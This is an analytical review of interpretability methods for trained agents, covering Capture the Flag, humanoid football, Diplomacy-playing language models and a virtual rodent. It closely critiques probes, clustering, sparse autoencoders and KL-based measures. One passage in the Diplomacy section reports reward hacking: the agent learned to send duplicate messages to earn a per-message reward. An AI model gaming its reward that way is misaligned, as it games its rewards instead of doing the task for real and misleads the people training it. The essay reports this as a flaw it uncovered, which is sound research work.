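Clusters for room type and respawning are weak evidence that the agent learned anything. A respawning agent cannot move, and each type of indoor room has its own colour, so the network receives similar images at such moments. Even an untrained network would probably turn them into similar hidden states. The clusters for flag status are more informative. The researchers also mapped the self-play agent's hidden states, which clustered much less coherently, especially by flag possession. That agent had the same flag display on its screen, so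 the display alone cannot explain the FTW agent's clusters.

For football, Liu and colleagues drew one map from hidden states and another from raw observations, using 200,000 time steps from 512 games. They labelled the points using a small decision tree based on who had fallen, who was nearest to the ball and whether the ball was close to a goal. The hidden states clustered by these labels, but the raw observations did not. Separately, they compared dribbling with shooting and found that the two occupied different regions of the hidden-state map. They concluded that the agent perceives the two kinds of kick as different behaviours.

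t-SNE maps the raw observations using plain distances over all the inputs at once. Most of a football agent's observation describes its own joints, and only a few numbers describe the ball, so two moments with the same ball position but different leg positions can lie far apart. The raw observations could therefore contain all the relevant information and still form no clusters on the map. Their contrast with the hidden states shows that the network gives more weight to relations such as who is nearest to the ball, and less to posture.

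The separation of dribbling from shooting in the plot also doesn't show that dribbling is distinct from the rest of play. A linear probe that had to tell dribbling from everything else scored only 0.65 on the hidden state, against 0.63 on raw observations. The two results are compatible because the plot labels only two behaviours, and dribbling can lie well away from shooting while overlapping with others, such as running beside the ball.

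Successive time steps are close together, which was already a problem for the football probes and also affects the map. The sample includes about one step in four, or one every 0.11 seconds, so 30 neighbours could all come from the same three or four seconds of one match. A tight cluster may therefore be a single long fall. Liu and colleagues noticed that moments when the agent itself had fallen formed one compact cluster, while moments when its teammate had fallen were scattered. They suggested that getting up is more predictable than responding to a fallen teammate. The agent's own fall also changes dozens of its inputs, compared with only a handful for a teammate's fall, which could explain the difference too.

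### Units that follow a single fact

A unit is one of the numbers in the hidden state, and it is selective if its value alone is enough to reveal a fact. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against a scripted bot of medium skill. For each fact, they fitted a decision tree with a single split, which compares one unit with one threshold. If that comparison was right on more than 97% of the 450,000 steps, they called the unit distinctly selective. They highlighted four highly selective units in the FTW agent and two in the self-play agent. One FTW unit was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. They compared this unit to concept cells, which are neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person or thing.

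The 97% is plain accuracy, so a tree could reach it for a very rare fact by always answering "no". This probably doesn't explain the teammate unit, since a strong agent's teammate should carry the flag quite often against a medium bot. The researchers also plotted the distribution of the selective units' activations in different situations, which is better evidence than the accuracy.

This knowledge was spread over many units after 45,000 games, and by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it. A fact can be readable from many units together but not reliably from any one of them. Suppose each of 64 units is half a standard deviation more active when the teammate has the flag, and their noise is independent. A threshold on one unit is then right about 60% of the time. Summing all 64 multiplies the separation by the square root of 64, which gives four standard deviations, so a threshold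 on the sum is right about 98% of the time. A linear probe would succeed in that network, but the search for selective units would find none.

It is unknown why the fact moved into one unit. It may be because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which makes a single unit a convenient place to store a fact that stays true until some event ends it. The analyst's label and search procedure stayed the same throughout, so the change occurred in the agent's network.

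Jaderberg and colleagues examined another unit, which follows whether an opponent is holding a flag, by measuring how strongly its activation depended on each pixel. In one sequence, the unit was most sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then two steps later to both opponents. Two steps after that, once the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, it was most sensitive to the information displayed on the screen. The unit therefore combines what happens in the scene with an indicator that the game supplies, so describing it as a concept of possession would be incomplete.

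Liu and colleagues found units in the football agent that track shooting and being on the ground, again using only a threshold. Both concern the player's own body. The unit for being on the ground could simply relay the observations, and the shooting unit might help prepare the kick. Both are less surprising than a unit that tracks what a teammate is carrying in a network with pixel inputs.

It would be natural to assume that such clean units matter most to the agent. Ari Morcos, David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick tested that assumption in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They scored a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activation for its favourite class of image with its average for all the others:

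selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A unit that averages 0.8 for its favourite class and 0.2 elsewhere scores 0.6. They then switched units off by fixing their activation and measured how much the network's performance fell. Highly selective units were no more important than units that responded to a mix of classes. Morcos and Rabinowitz also co-wrote the Capture the Flag study.

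Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers an image classifier's overall accuracy, but found that selectivity helps predict the loss of accuracy on particular classes. For Capture the Flag, that result would suggest measuring more than the win rate. With the teammate unit switched off, the agent might win nearly as often but behave differently whenever its teammate had the flag. It is uncertain how far either finding applies to such an agent, because an image classifier has no memory to maintain, and a recurrent agent may have fewer spare copies of a fact it must remember.

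### Sorting play into recurring behaviours

Jaderberg and colleagues also grouped what the agents did, using a method inspired by research on mouse behaviour. They cut games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and where the flags were. They reduced each clip to 128 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. A clustering algorithm sorted the codes into 32 groups, and the researchers then looked at the groups and named them.

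Three of the clusters became more or less common as training progressed. Camping in the opponents' base, which means waiting there for their flag to reappear, emerged early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base increased again towards the end, as the agent's internal penalty for conceding a capture doubled. This timing is consistent with the evolved penalty encouraging defence, but nobody tested this by training a second agent with the penalty held constant.

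The clusters are built from the 56 features, not the hidden state, so two styles of play that differ only in aiming or jumping would fall into the same cluster. The researchers also fixed the number of clusters at 32. One of the recurring behaviours they list is respawning, during which an agent can do nothing, so that cluster describes only a situation. Many of the others mix a situation with a choice the agent makes.

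The mixture affects comparisons of how often a behaviour occurs. An agent can wait for a flag to reappear only while the flag is missing. Suppose it camps on 60% of those steps. If the flag is missing 10% of the time, the agent camps for 6% of the game. If a stronger team keeps the flag away 20% of the time, camping rises to 12%, even though the agent is no more inclined to camp. Dividing by the number of opportunities would correct for this. Jaderberg and colleagues found base camping only in FTW agents that had both the fast and the slow LSTM. This result is easier to attribute to the agent, because the version without the slow LSTM had the same evolved rewards and played the same bot. A difference in opportunities could change how often camping occurs, but would be unlikely to remove it altogether.

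The researchers linked the two kinds of analysis by marking three of the behaviours on the t-SNE map, where each had its own regions. This could mean that the hidden state encodes a plan to camp or defend, or only that the hidden state and the behaviour clusters both follow flag status and location.

### Joint and individual behaviour

A method with a better way of separating conduct from circumstances comes from Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*. It needs only recordings of states and actions, with no access to the agents' networks or rewards. It describes each recorded game with one code for the joint behaviour of the team and one further code for each agent. Training maximises

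E[Σ log π_i(a_i | s, z_i)] − β · ( Σ KL(q(z_i | game) ‖ p(z_i | z_joint)) + KL(q(z_joint | game) ‖ p(z_joint)) )

The first term rewards codes z_i from which a reconstructed policy π_i can predict what agent i did. The second term links the two levels by penalising individual codes that are hard to predict from the joint code. The last term keeps the joint code simple. The weight β sets the strength of the penalties.

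The reconstructed policy receives the state s as well as the code, so the code only has to capture how this agent acts in states where another might act differently. The Capture the Flag autoencoder had to reconstruct the game features, so its codes had to describe situations. The newer method does not fully separate behaviour from situation, because the network that produces the codes takes the whole game as input and can encode some of the situation too.

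A small coordination game shows why it helps to examine both joint and individual codes. Two agents each move to region A or region B, and both earn a reward unless they both choose B. Across 50 training runs, each agent on its own showed two behaviours, giving four possible combinations. The joint codes formed three dominant clusters, one for each rewarded combination. In one run the team kept switching between two of these combinations, and the individual codes revealed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept changing its destination. Total reward would have shown none of this, since all three combinations earn the same reward.

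Omidshafiei and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated running animal, with one agent controlling the back leg and another the front. Two gaits had nearly the same code for the back leg but very different codes for the front, and the recorded movements matched this pattern. In numerical tests on two simple games, the two-level design predicted actions far better than a version with only a joint code. It did not produce noticeably tighter joint clusters, so its advantage is in attributing behaviour to individual agents.

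Omidshafiei and colleagues tested their method against human labels on hide-and-seek agents trained and released by OpenAI, whose researchers had labelled four snapshots from training as "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei's team mixed 100 games from each snapshot and clustered them without the labels, and the clusters corresponded well to the labels. But every game from a snapshot carried the same label, whether or not anyone built a fort in it. The snapshots may also differ in players' speed or in how they turn, and any such difference would help to separate them. The test therefore shows that the method can recover which version of the agents was playing, but it is weaker evidence that the method found fort building.

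*RODE* (2020), by Tonghan Wang, Tarun Gupta and colleagues, builds the groups into the agents instead of looking for them afterwards. They tested this method for teams on battles in the video game StarCraft II. It learns which actions have similar effects, groups them and treats each group as a role. Every few steps a selector gives each agent a role, and the agent can choose only among that role's actions until the next selection. Because a role limits what the agent can do, it is certainly a fact about the agent, but for the same reason it would not be a discovery to find that RODE agents divide into roles. Nobody assigns the roles when one football player chases the ball and the other runs upfield, so an analyst who calls these behaviours roles has to show that the division is more than a description of where the players happened to be.

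### Sparse autoencoders and the Diplomacy agents

More recent work looks for recurring behaviour in agents built from language models. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. The agent was Qwen3-235B, a later and larger relative of the Qwen2.5 models. They compared a training run in which the agent improved with one in which it did not. Most of their analysis used 900 game transcripts from the successful run.

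Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder. It takes a language model's activation vector x at one token (a word or part of a word) and converts it into a much longer list of features:

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training requires the original activations to be reconstructable from z and penalises active features, so only a few are active at any token. Those few often correspond to something a person can name.

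The autoencoder in this study came from a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Yan and colleagues had Gemma read the transcripts of Qwen's games and recorded which of about 262,000 features were active in the passages Qwen wrote. The features therefore describe how Gemma represents Qwen's text. If a feature for royal titles becomes more active over training, Qwen's writing has changed, but we cannot tell from this how Qwen's own network represents royalty, or whether it does. In that respect the method is closer to the behaviour clusters of Capture the Flag than to the t-SNE maps.

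The researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training, and had a language model describe each one and rate how interesting it was. They discarded the uninteresting ones and had a language model group the rest into "Meta-Features". One group combined four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles, and showed the agent increasingly adopting an imperial persona. Other groups covered the agent dividing the map into spheres of influence, correcting itself mid-thought and switching to foreign languages.

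One feature revealed a flaw in the rewards. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent in certain phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which brought no reward. A text search confirmed both habits, so this finding doesn't depend on what Gemma's features mean or how they were grouped.

Yan and colleagues tested their groupings unusually thoroughly. They compared hypotheses from Meta-Features with hypotheses from single features and with ones a language model produced by summarising the games. Three experts rated each hypothesis for helpfulness and clarity. Language-model judges, and later 32 volunteers, saw one passage from early in training and one from late, and had to say which came later, both with and without the hypothesis.

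| Source of hypothesis | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Judges: significant improvement | Volunteers: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts liked the summaries best, even though the summaries helped least in telling early play from late. The test is somewhat unfair to summaries because they tend to describe long-term strategy, which a short passage rarely reveals. Even so, a hypothesis can sound convincing to people who know the system well and still be of no use for this task.

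The result of 26 out of 29 may partly reflect how the passages were chosen. For a behaviour said to increase, the researchers took the late passage from places where the feature was strongly active and picked the early passage at random. A judge told that imperial language increases will choose the passage that mentions the emperor, even if imperial language was equally common throughout training. When both passages were drawn at random, feature hypotheses raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the selected passages, which suggests some real signal. However, the gains of 34 to 53 points listed for the best Meta-Features come from selected passages.

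The volunteers' results varied widely, from a gain of 52 points for spheres of influence to a loss of 28 for foreign languages, where several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. The volunteers gave only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses. The study describes comparing identical pairs with and without each hypothesis, but every published gain equals the accuracy minus about 48%, which suggests that the study used one pooled baseline for all the hypotheses.

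Finally, the researchers added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%, and they reported a t-statistic of 2.91 with a p-value of 0.006. They describe ten games with the added instructions and ten without. If the published spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a t-statistic of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and reaching 2.91 would take 20 games per condition. The control player also received no extra advice, so the gain could come from these particular behaviours or from having any sensible advice about Diplomacy.

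## How movement is represented: motor intentions and practised skills

Before their humanoid football players entered a match, Liu and colleagues gave them a fixed motor module and four practised skills to stay close to. This limits what an analyst can claim to have discovered. If a player runs with a human-like stride or kicks much as it would in a shooting drill, some of the resemblance follows from the training.

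### From motion capture to a motor module

The motor module is based on motion-capture recordings that a studio's other clients had commissioned for an unrelated project. Liu and colleagues cut the 560 clips of individual players into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds. About 100 snippets show people on the ground or getting up from it, for example after a goalkeeper's dive or a slide tackle. The recordings show how players kick but do not include the ball's position.

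A snippet records only a series of poses, not the forces that produced them. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each snippet, with a reward for matching the recorded movement. They then ran each policy many times, adding noise to its joint commands but recording the commands it had chosen before the noise was added. The noise pushed the body off the recorded path, so the data also include recoveries from small errors.

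The final step condensed all this into one controller by maximising

E[ Σ log π(a_t | x_t, z_t) + β · ( log p(z_t | z_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | z_{t−1}, x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+k}) ) ]

Here x_t is the state of the body at step t, a_t is the joint command and z_t is a code of 60 numbers. The encoder q maps the next k states of the body to a probability distribution over codes. The decoder π receives only the present state and the code, and the first term rewards it for reproducing the recorded command. Because the decoder doesn't receive the future states, any information it needs about the coming movement has to pass through the code.

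The rest of the objective limits how much information the code can carry. The distribution p is a simple prediction of the next code from the previous one. Averaged over the encoder's codes, the difference in brackets is −D(q‖p), so the objective includes a KL penalty for departing from that prediction. For two bell curves of the same width σ whose centres are d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2σ². Shifting one of the 60 numbers by one σ therefore adds 0.5β to the penalty, and shifting it by three σ adds 4.5β. The encoder does best if it changes the code gradually and includes only information that improves the commands.

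Only the decoder is used in the football player, and its weights stay fixed. The player's policy replaces the encoder. Every 30 milliseconds, the policy samples a new code, and the decoder combines this code with the state of the body to set target positions for the 56 joints.

### What the code stands for

Liu and colleagues call the code a motor intention because it determines what the body will do over a short period. The name fits the encoder best, since it computes the code from the movement that follows. In a match, there is no future movement to summarise yet, so the policy outputs a code whose meaning depends on what the decoder does with it. A motor intention is therefore something like "swing this leg through now", not an intention to pass or score.

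Random codes are more likely than random joint targets to produce coordinated movements like those in the recordings, so an untrained player has a better chance of finding useful behaviour. This advantage doesn't come from having fewer numbers to choose, since the code has 60 and the joint command it replaces has 56. The objective doesn't require any single number in the code to stand for something a person could name, such as lifting the left knee.

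The analyses of the football player's hidden state reveal little about how movement is represented, because the probes, the t-SNE maps and the search for selective units all used the policy's LSTM, which comes before the motor module. A probe of the LSTM can detect almost perfectly whether the player is on the ground, but this doesn't show how the network coordinates arms and legs to get up. One could probe the decoder's three hidden layers of 1,024 units each in the same way.

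Another way to study a motor code is to change it and watch the body. Hua, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training*, did this with single simulated animals whose code came from practice on several tasks, without motion capture. One network learned all the tasks, and each task had its own learned vector, which the researchers scaled to length one and blurred with noise during training. They then blended the vectors of two tasks, z_i and z_j:

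z' = normalise( c · z_i + (1 − c) · z_j )

Blending the vectors for running at 1 and 2 metres per second made a simulated cheetah run at 1.2, 1.5 or 1.7 metres per second with no further training. Blending the vectors for running and jumping made it try to jump as it ran. The researchers searched for the blending weight, c, that best fitted each target. The result therefore shows that intermediate speeds lie somewhere between the two running vectors, but not that an equal blend gives 1.5 metres per second.

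The same experiment would be informative for motor intentions. One could average the codes from a jog and a sprint and see whether the decoder produces a medium run or a stumble. This would be harder than in the cheetah's case, because a task vector stays constant throughout an episode while the football code changes about 33 times a second, so the two runs would have to be in step before averaging their codes.

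### Four drills and the priors distilled from them

The motor module makes human-like movement easier but does not favour any particular use of it. To teach useful skills, Liu and colleagues trained players alone on four drills:

- *Follow*: stay close to a target that moves around the pitch.
- *Dribble*: keep the ball close to a moving target.
- *Shoot*: score within three steps of contact with the ball, often a single kick, since a kick usually lasts two or three steps.
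- *Kick-to-target*: get the ball to a distant fixed point within a window of two to six seconds.

In dribbling, for instance, the reward at each step was e^(−d/2), where d is the distance in metres between the ball and the target. The reward was 1 when the ball was on the target and 0.37 when it was two metres away. The researchers trained a separate population of players for each drill and kept the best player as the expert. Training lasted 5 billion steps, or 2.5 billion for *follow*, the easiest drill.

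An expert cannot take part in a match because it needs a target as input and a football pitch has none. The researchers therefore trained a second policy, the drill prior, to imitate each expert without the target as input. They also removed the goal from the *shoot* prior's inputs so that it would learn kicking in general. Training minimised the average of D(expert‖prior), which is lowest when the prior matches the expert's average behaviour across all the targets it might be chasing. Suppose a dribbling expert turns left with probability 0.9 when the target is on its left and 0.1 when the target is on its right. If both cases are equally common and the prior's other inputs don't reveal the target's position, the prior turns left half the time, so it still dribbles but no longer heads for a particular target.

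To write out the KL penalty that kept players near these priors during the full game, let π be the player's policy, μ_1 to μ_4 the priors and w_1 to w_4 weights that add up to 1. At every step the penalty is proportional to

D( π ‖ w_1μ_1 + w_2μ_2 + w_3μ_3 + w_4μ_4 )

Population-based training sets the weights and the overall strength of the penalty. Both policies and priors are distributions over motor intentions, so the penalty compares intended movements, not their effects on the ball.

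Using a mixture matters, because nobody can follow a target and shoot in the same instant. The mixture is always at least as large as any one of its parts w_iμ_i, and it follows that

D(π ‖ mixture) ≤ D(π ‖ μ_i) − ln w_i for every prior i

If the four drill priors have equal weights, a player that matches the *shoot* prior exactly incurs a penalty of at most −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, however little its movement resembles the other three drills. Adding four separate penalties together would instead penalise the same player for not dribbling.

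### Which skill a player resembles, and when

The drill priors influence the player only through this penalty in training, and in a match the policy chooses its motor intentions without them. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether the player still used the practised skills and switched between them. They let it play for an hour, about 120,000 steps, and ran the four drill policies on the same situations. At each step they measured the KL divergence from the player's policy to each drill policy.

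On average the player was closest to *follow*, as expected, since it spends most of a match running. The researchers then lined up all the left-foot kicks and averaged the divergences before and after them. As the player prepared to kick, it moved away from *follow*, and during the kick it came closer to *shoot*, *dribble* and *kick-to-target*. Afterwards all four divergences returned to their usual levels. In one scoring move, the player kicked the ball twice and moved closer to the *shoot* prior just before each kick.

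The training penalty caused part of this similarity. It discouraged movements that resembled none of the four drills, so a trained player should be expected to stay close to the mixture. The agent in the published videos was also trained in two generations. In the second, the researchers added a penalty for departing from the best player of the first, which may explain some of the agent's resemblance to the drills.

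The timing is more interesting, because the mixture weights stay the same at every step and the penalty doesn't specify when to kick. The penalty would be small whether a player ran past the ball in the style of *follow* or stopped to shoot, so the rewards for playing football had to determine which it did.

The changes in divergence could have a duller explanation. A player may simply become more precise when it prepares to kick, and a narrower distribution usually has a larger KL divergence from a broad one. Part of this effect cancels when one subtracts one divergence from another, because all four contain the same term for the player's own spread:

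D(π‖follow) − D(π‖shoot) = E_π[ ln( shoot(z) / follow(z) ) ]

The difference between the two divergences measures how much more probable the player's motor intentions are under one prior than under the other. Suppose the divergence from *follow* rises from 4 to 7 during a kick, while the divergence from *shoot* falls from 9 to 8. Subtracting the *shoot* divergence from the *follow* divergence gives −5 before the kick and −1 during it. Typical intentions were therefore about 150 times more probable under *follow* before the kick, but less than 3 times more probable during it. *Follow* would still be the better match, but by a much smaller margin. Greater precision could still cause some of that shift if the *shoot* prior is narrower than the *follow* prior. A player that keeps the same average motor intention but varies less around it can then move away from *follow* and closer to *shoot*,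 which is the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. Comparing the average intentions before and during a kick would help to distinguish greater precision from a change in the intended movement.

It is also unclear whether the player selects a particular skill. The *follow* prior has no information about the ball, so almost any kick will diverge from it. The other three priors come from drills in which players kick or push a ball at their feet, and the player's behaviour moves closer to all three at once. The hour of play therefore separates handling the ball from running, but does little to separate a shot from a dribble. It would help to compare kicks with moments when the ball was just as close but the player did not kick. If the divergence from *shoot* also fell at those moments, the fall would reflect the ball's position and not a decision to shoot.

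KL divergence also compares only the policies' outputs. A player could produce these curves even if it had merged the drills into a single way of moving, with no part of its network devoted to shooting.

### A value for each kind of reward

Liu and colleagues examined the player's value function, which predicts future reward, during the same scoring move. The function has four outputs, called channels, one for each reward used in training. One predicts the reward for scoring and another the penalty for conceding. The third predicts the reward for moving quickly towards the ball, which only the player on each team who is closest to the ball receives. The fourth predicts the reward for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. Each channel has its own weight and discount factor, and the player's total value is the sum of the four.

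The channel for running towards the ball was the largest for most of the move. At the first kick, deep in the player's own half, the channel for moving the ball towards goal contributed significantly. The scoring channel became significant at the second kick, rose further once the shot was on its way and fell when the ball went in. A forecast of scoring should fall at that point, because the reward has arrived and play restarts from random positions.

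The relative sizes of the channels are hard to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 100, while a goal that is certain to come in one second and gives a reward of 1 has a value of only about 0.72. The weights may correct for some of this difference, but the running channel may still be large only because its reward arrives constantly. Changes within one channel are easier to interpret, so the rise in the scoring channel before the goal is the more convincing part of the result.

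Liu and colleagues present the channels as a way to gauge what drives the player's behaviour, but the connection is indirect. During training, the value function estimates which motor intentions lead to more reward, and the policy shifts towards them. During the match, the policy chooses actions without using the value function. The scoring channel therefore shows that the agent's value network could identify a promising shot, but not that the forecast caused the shot. One successful move also isn't enough to tell how often the forecast is wrong.

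### Training without the drills or the dense rewards

A more direct way to test whether the drills matter is to leave them out and compare the results, which is called an ablation study. Liu and colleagues trained players under four schemes, with three populations of 16 for each, and rated them against the same evaluation agents.

Without the drill priors, the players performed poorly and their results varied a lot between populations. In two of the three populations, they never learned to run and rolled along the floor instead. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. All of them had the motor module built from human movement. Because a single motor intention covers only a moment, the module evidently lets a player combine human-like moments into a longer movement that no footballer would make. The hundred or so snippets of people on the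 ground may have made rolling easier, but nobody trained a module without them to check.

A second group kept the drill priors but received rewards only for goals scored and conceded. These players performed very poorly in all three populations. They learned to score, but they moved slowly and could not get up after falling. None of the four drills includes getting up, so players had to learn it elsewhere. Players trained with the standard rewards learned it quickly, recovering from 80% of their falls after six hours of training. The reward for moving towards the ball probably explains the difference, because a fallen player who gets back into play earns it long before any goal is scored.

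The standard scheme, with drill priors and simple dense rewards, produced the best players in all three populations. Adding two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking towards the teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch, made the players somewhat weaker, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflicted, and that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune so many weights.

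The ablations are good evidence that the drills shaped what the players learned, and the contrast is too large to be due to chance, even with only three populations per scheme. They don't show that a finished player depends on anything it kept from the drills, since the drills might only have steered it away from rolling early in training. They also don't measure how much the motor module contributed, because all four schemes included it.

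Several of the same researchers later studied football with real robots. In *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues trained small humanoids with 20 joints to play one against one, first in simulation and then on a real pitch without further training. They used no human motion capture, and this time getting up had a separate practice stage. One policy learned to get up and another to score. A KL penalty then kept the full player's policy close to the getting-up policy while the robot was on the ground, and close to the scoring policy while it was upright. An analysis of skill alignment would be less informative for these robots, because the training procedure determined which skill applied when.

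### Looking inside a motor network

The football study leaves open how a network represents movement close to the joints. Josh Merel, one of its researchers, had already studied this in a simpler setting. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) trained a single network to control a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and a camera on its head. The network learned to jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl and tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. It received no task label and had to identify each task from the camera images.

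The network had a recurrent core, which learned to predict rewards, followed by one to three recurrent policy layers, which produced the movements. To find out what each part encoded, the researchers sorted moments of behaviour into 50 groups and computed the average activity of a layer in each group. They then recorded how similar every pair of groups was in a matrix K. A second matrix, L, held the similarities between the same groups according to measured features of the movement, such as the speed of the joints. After centring both matrices, one can compare them with

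CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² )

This index, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when the two matrices have the same pattern. It is high if, for example, running resembles jumping but not grooming both in a layer's activity and in joint speeds. The method does not require a probe for each fact, but the result depends on which features the researchers chose to measure.

The policy layers reflected movements on a scale of fractions of a second, and did so similarly across tasks. The core reflected slower changes and differed from task to task. Some of this division was built in, as with the football drills, because the core learned only from predicting rewards and received no training signal for movement. But all the layers within the policy were trained for the same purpose, and in networks with three of them, the first still reflected slow features more strongly and the last fast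 ones. Even the last layer did not encode forces or joint movements strongly, which suggests that the network organised its activity around behaviours such as running more than around individual joints.

Merel and colleagues also changed the activity directly in two trained networks performing the double tap. When they held 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer at their average values, the rodent could no longer perform a spinning jump properly. Doing the same to core units left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the ball. This test was not very specific, since freezing half of the layer next to the output would probably disturb many movements. In a more specific test, they overwrote a layer's state with the activity recorded during a spin, and in some cases the rodent began to spin in the middle of another task. This worked more reliably in layers near the output, and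 it depended on the rodent's posture at the time. Overwriting the core's state rarely produced spins and instead triggered short dashes like those of a rodent searching the maze.

These interventions support the claim that some activity in the policy layers produces a recognisable movement, and that activity further upstream affects where the movement goes. The football data cannot support this claim. The interventions also show why any explanation has to include posture. In the football player too, the decoder combines the code with the state of the body, so the same motor intention may produce different movements in a standing player and a fallen one.

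Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) provide a further check using real rats. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, they trained a virtual rodent to copy the movements of freely moving rats and compared its network with neurons recorded from the same animals. The network closely resembles the football motor module. An encoder compresses the rat's next 20 to 200 milliseconds of movement into a code, and a decoder combines the code with the body's current state to produce joint torques. The network thus works out the forces needed to get from the current position to a desired one, which neuroscientists call inverse dynamics.

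For each neuron, Aldarondo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted its firing in 20-millisecond bins, and tested it on held-out data. Among the measured features of the rats' movements, posture predicted firing best. The activity of the virtual rodent's network predicted it better still, in both motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum (a deeper region involved in movement), even though posture was measured directly from the rats and the virtual rodent's movements deviated slightly from theirs. The first layer of the network's decoder gave the best predictions.

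In a later *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported that a software bug had dropped spikes from some recordings and caused their quality filter to reject usable cells. The repaired data include 2,654 cells from the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 from motor cortex instead of 843. The results held, with effects of similar size, which is reassuring given how many cells were added.

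A large network might predict neurons well just because the regression can draw on many useful combinations of posture and future movement. To test a related possibility, the researchers trained networks to control bodies with the wrong mass, from half to twice the normal value, or with a head that was too heavy or too light for the body. These networks had just as many units, but many of them were worse at imitating the rats and predicting the neurons. Learning the mechanics of a realistic body therefore seems to explain part of the match between the networks and the neurons, though a good prediction doesn't establish that the brain performs the same computation.

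The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes how, by 2025, several groups had also built whole-body models of mice, and one had used simulated forelimb muscles to study how the brain encodes errors in predicted movement. Most of this research concerns how to turn a chosen movement into joint commands, which is the part of the problem that the football decoder solves. The virtual rodent of 2024 was always given a real rat's movement to perform, whereas a football player has to choose its own every 30 milliseconds, with a teammate and two opponents on the pitch.

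## How an agent takes account of teammates and opponents

The humanoid footballers receive their teammate's position and velocity at every step, but they may not respond to this information, because a policy can give some of its inputs almost no weight. Responding to a teammate also does not require much understanding. A player that swerves to avoid its teammate would swerve around a post in the same way. A better team player would also represent what the teammate's situation is worth, for example that a goal becomes more likely if an unmarked teammate gets the ball, or what the teammate intends to do next.

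Linear probes can be used to detect from an agent's hidden state whether its teammate is closest to the ball, but this doesn't show that the agent acts on that information or values it correctly. Researchers have moved players around the scene to measure how the agent responds, and have examined its reward forecasts to see how it values the information. They have done less to test for intentions.

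### Counterfactual policy divergence

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, introduced a measure of response called counterfactual policy divergence (CPD). They used a simpler predecessor of the humanoid game, in which each player was a sphere with two fixed arms that could accelerate, turn and jump. The measure captures how differently an agent would act if one object in the scene were somewhere else. For the humanoids, Liu and colleagues defined it as

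CPD(π, b) = E_s [ E_s′ [ D( π(·|s′) ‖ π(·|s) ) ] ]

Here b is the object, s is a game state, and s′ is the same state with b moved to a random point on the pitch. D is the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions in the two states, and the formula averages D over many states and placements. If the agent ignores where the object is, the average is zero.

The humanoid's policy is a set of bell curves, one for each of the 60 numbers in its motor intention. For a single number, let μ and σ be the centre and width of the curve before the move, and μ′ and σ′ those after it. Then

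D = ln(σ/σ′) + (σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²) / 2σ² − 1/2

Suppose this number controls turning, the width is always 0.5 and the centre is currently 0.2. Moving the teammate to the other side of the pitch shifts the centre to −0.1, and the divergence is 0.3²/0.5, or 0.18. Moving the ball shifts the centre to −1.3, and the divergence is 1.5²/0.5, or 4.5. By this measure the ball has 25 times the teammate's influence, although it shifts the average action only five times as far, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift. Ratios between objects therefore exaggerate the differences in behaviour.

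CPD depends on the width too. If the width were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same two shifts would give 0.72 and 18, four times the earlier values. Policies tend to become more precise during training, so CPD can rise even when the average action shifts no more than before. The ratio between the two values would still be 25, so ratios are safer to interpret than raw values. CPD also counts a wider spread of actions as influence. If moving the teammate doubled the width from 0.5 to 1 without moving the centre, the divergence would be about 0.81.

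### Growing sensitivity to other players

After about five hours of training, the ball's influence on a humanoid player was 40 times that of its teammate and 700 times that of either opponent. By the end of training, it was less than 5 times the teammate's and 10 times an opponent's. If the widths of the bell curves stay roughly constant when objects move, the square roots of these ratios show how far moving the ball typically shifts the motor intention compared with moving another player. By this measure, moving the ball early in training shifted the intention about 6 times as far as moving the teammate and about 26 times as far as moving an opponent. At the end, it shifted the intention about 2 and 3 times as far. Liu and colleagues also found that the other players' influence rose significantly, so the ratios did not fall merely because the ball mattered less.

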